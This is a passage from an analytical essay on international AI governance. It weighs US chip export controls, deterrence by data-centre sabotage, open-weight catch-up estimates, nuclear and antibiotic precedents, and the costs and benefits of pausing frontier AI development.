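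A limit also affects the leader and the follower differently. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American advantage. The Chinese government could see a freeze on AI at the current level in a similar way, because American companies have the strongest models.

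The United States has been able to restrict exports of advanced chips to China since 2022 because a few companies, including the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML, control essential steps in making them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report led by Chinese and British contributors, concludes that such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and that they leave less room for cooperation. It recommends a framework centred on the United Nations. Several Chinese technology companies that contributed to the report would benefit if the controls ended. The report also judges the controls by whether they stop AI from spreading, but controls that fail to do that may still delay a rival. Each restriction probably weakens US leverage over the supply chain, however, because it gives China another reason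 to make its own chips.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a form of restraint that requires no agreement. Each power would deter the other from seeking a dominant AI by threatening to sabotage its data centres. The powers would not need to trust each other, but each would have to recognise a dangerous project in time, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

### Open-weight models and leakage

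The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading closed ones. Developers can't recall open-weight models, and users can remove their safeguards with little computing power. A limit that only the leading companies observed would therefore provide only a temporary delay.

Ivanov's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Suppose the best open-weight models are six months behind and the leaders improve by 16.6 points a year, the trend Ivanov cites for the most capable models overall, which makes the gap 8.3 points. If the leaders stopped, open-weight developers improving at 13.3 points a year would catch up in about seven and a half months. If a perplexity limit slowed the leaders to 52% of their former speed, catching up would take about 21 months. It could take longer in both cases, because open-weight developers learn from the leaders' products and would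 have less to copy.

Leakage would mean that the limit itself moved researchers, investment or customers to developers it did not cover. The open-weight models would not count if they would have appeared anyway. Similarly, most of the growth in farm antibiotic use came from local demand for meat, not from farms moving to avoid European rules. There is little direct evidence on whether limits on AI training cause leakage, because no country has kept one in place long enough to observe the result. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for only 19 days in June.

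It is easier to predict how companies would shift between kinds of AI work than how work would move between countries. If pretraining were limited, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. A rule that companies had to meet before releasing a model would still let them use it internally, including to build its successor, which is the use that Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow. Signs that work was moving abroad to avoid an agreement would include chip orders and researchers moving to countries outside it soon after it took effect, and faster than before.

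### Choosing a precedent

Proposals for controlling dangerous AI mostly draw on comparisons with nuclear technology, and they include an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Critics reply that AI differs because it is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

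Hatz accepts these differences but argues a precedent can be useful without being similar. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which approaches failed, or make ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. The Baruch Plan failed, for example, but it shows governments once seriously considered giving up control of a decisive technology. One author in the review attributes the later success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to timing, since by then both superpowers were vulnerable and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

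Under this defence, almost any history will seem instructive, because success counts as a model and failure as a warning. A writer can then choose the history that suits a conclusion already reached. Scholars in the review also caution that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can tell which of its features decided the outcome. Comparing several technologies helps with that problem. Antibiotics resemble AI in ways that nuclear weapons do not, because private companies sell them, millions of people benefit from them and the harm comes partly from ordinary use. Nuclear weapons are the better comparison for a race between two powers over a scarce physical input.

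### The case against restraint

Some people think slowing AI would do great harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and acknowledges that refusing to build it would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He still concludes that development must slow down. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and value competition between companies because it helps prevent concentration of power.

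The disagreement depends largely on how much risk a delay would remove. Suppose AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year and a pause delayed this by one year. To save more lives than the delay lost, counting only people alive today, the pause would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about one in 800. Someone who takes that catastrophe seriously will consider this a small reduction. But a pause might not reduce the chance if less careful developers carried on, and it could increase the chance if they took the lead.

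Enforcement also carries risks. EleutherAI's researchers warn that being able to halt AI development completely would require giving a regulator enormous power. Ball doubts that absolute control is achievable or desirable, and proposes letting companies volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. This scheme would be much easier to pass than a ban, but a company that valued speed over legal protection could stay out.

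Governments may also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI could change beyond recognition in the several years that Congress can take to act. That is a reason to prepare limits early, but early limits rely on guesses about which systems will be dangerous. EleutherAI's researchers therefore want an early warning system built on repeated audits of old and new AI models. This would let governments wait until the evidence justified a halt, although the researchers' own model suggests that every safe path has a dangerous one that looks almost the same.
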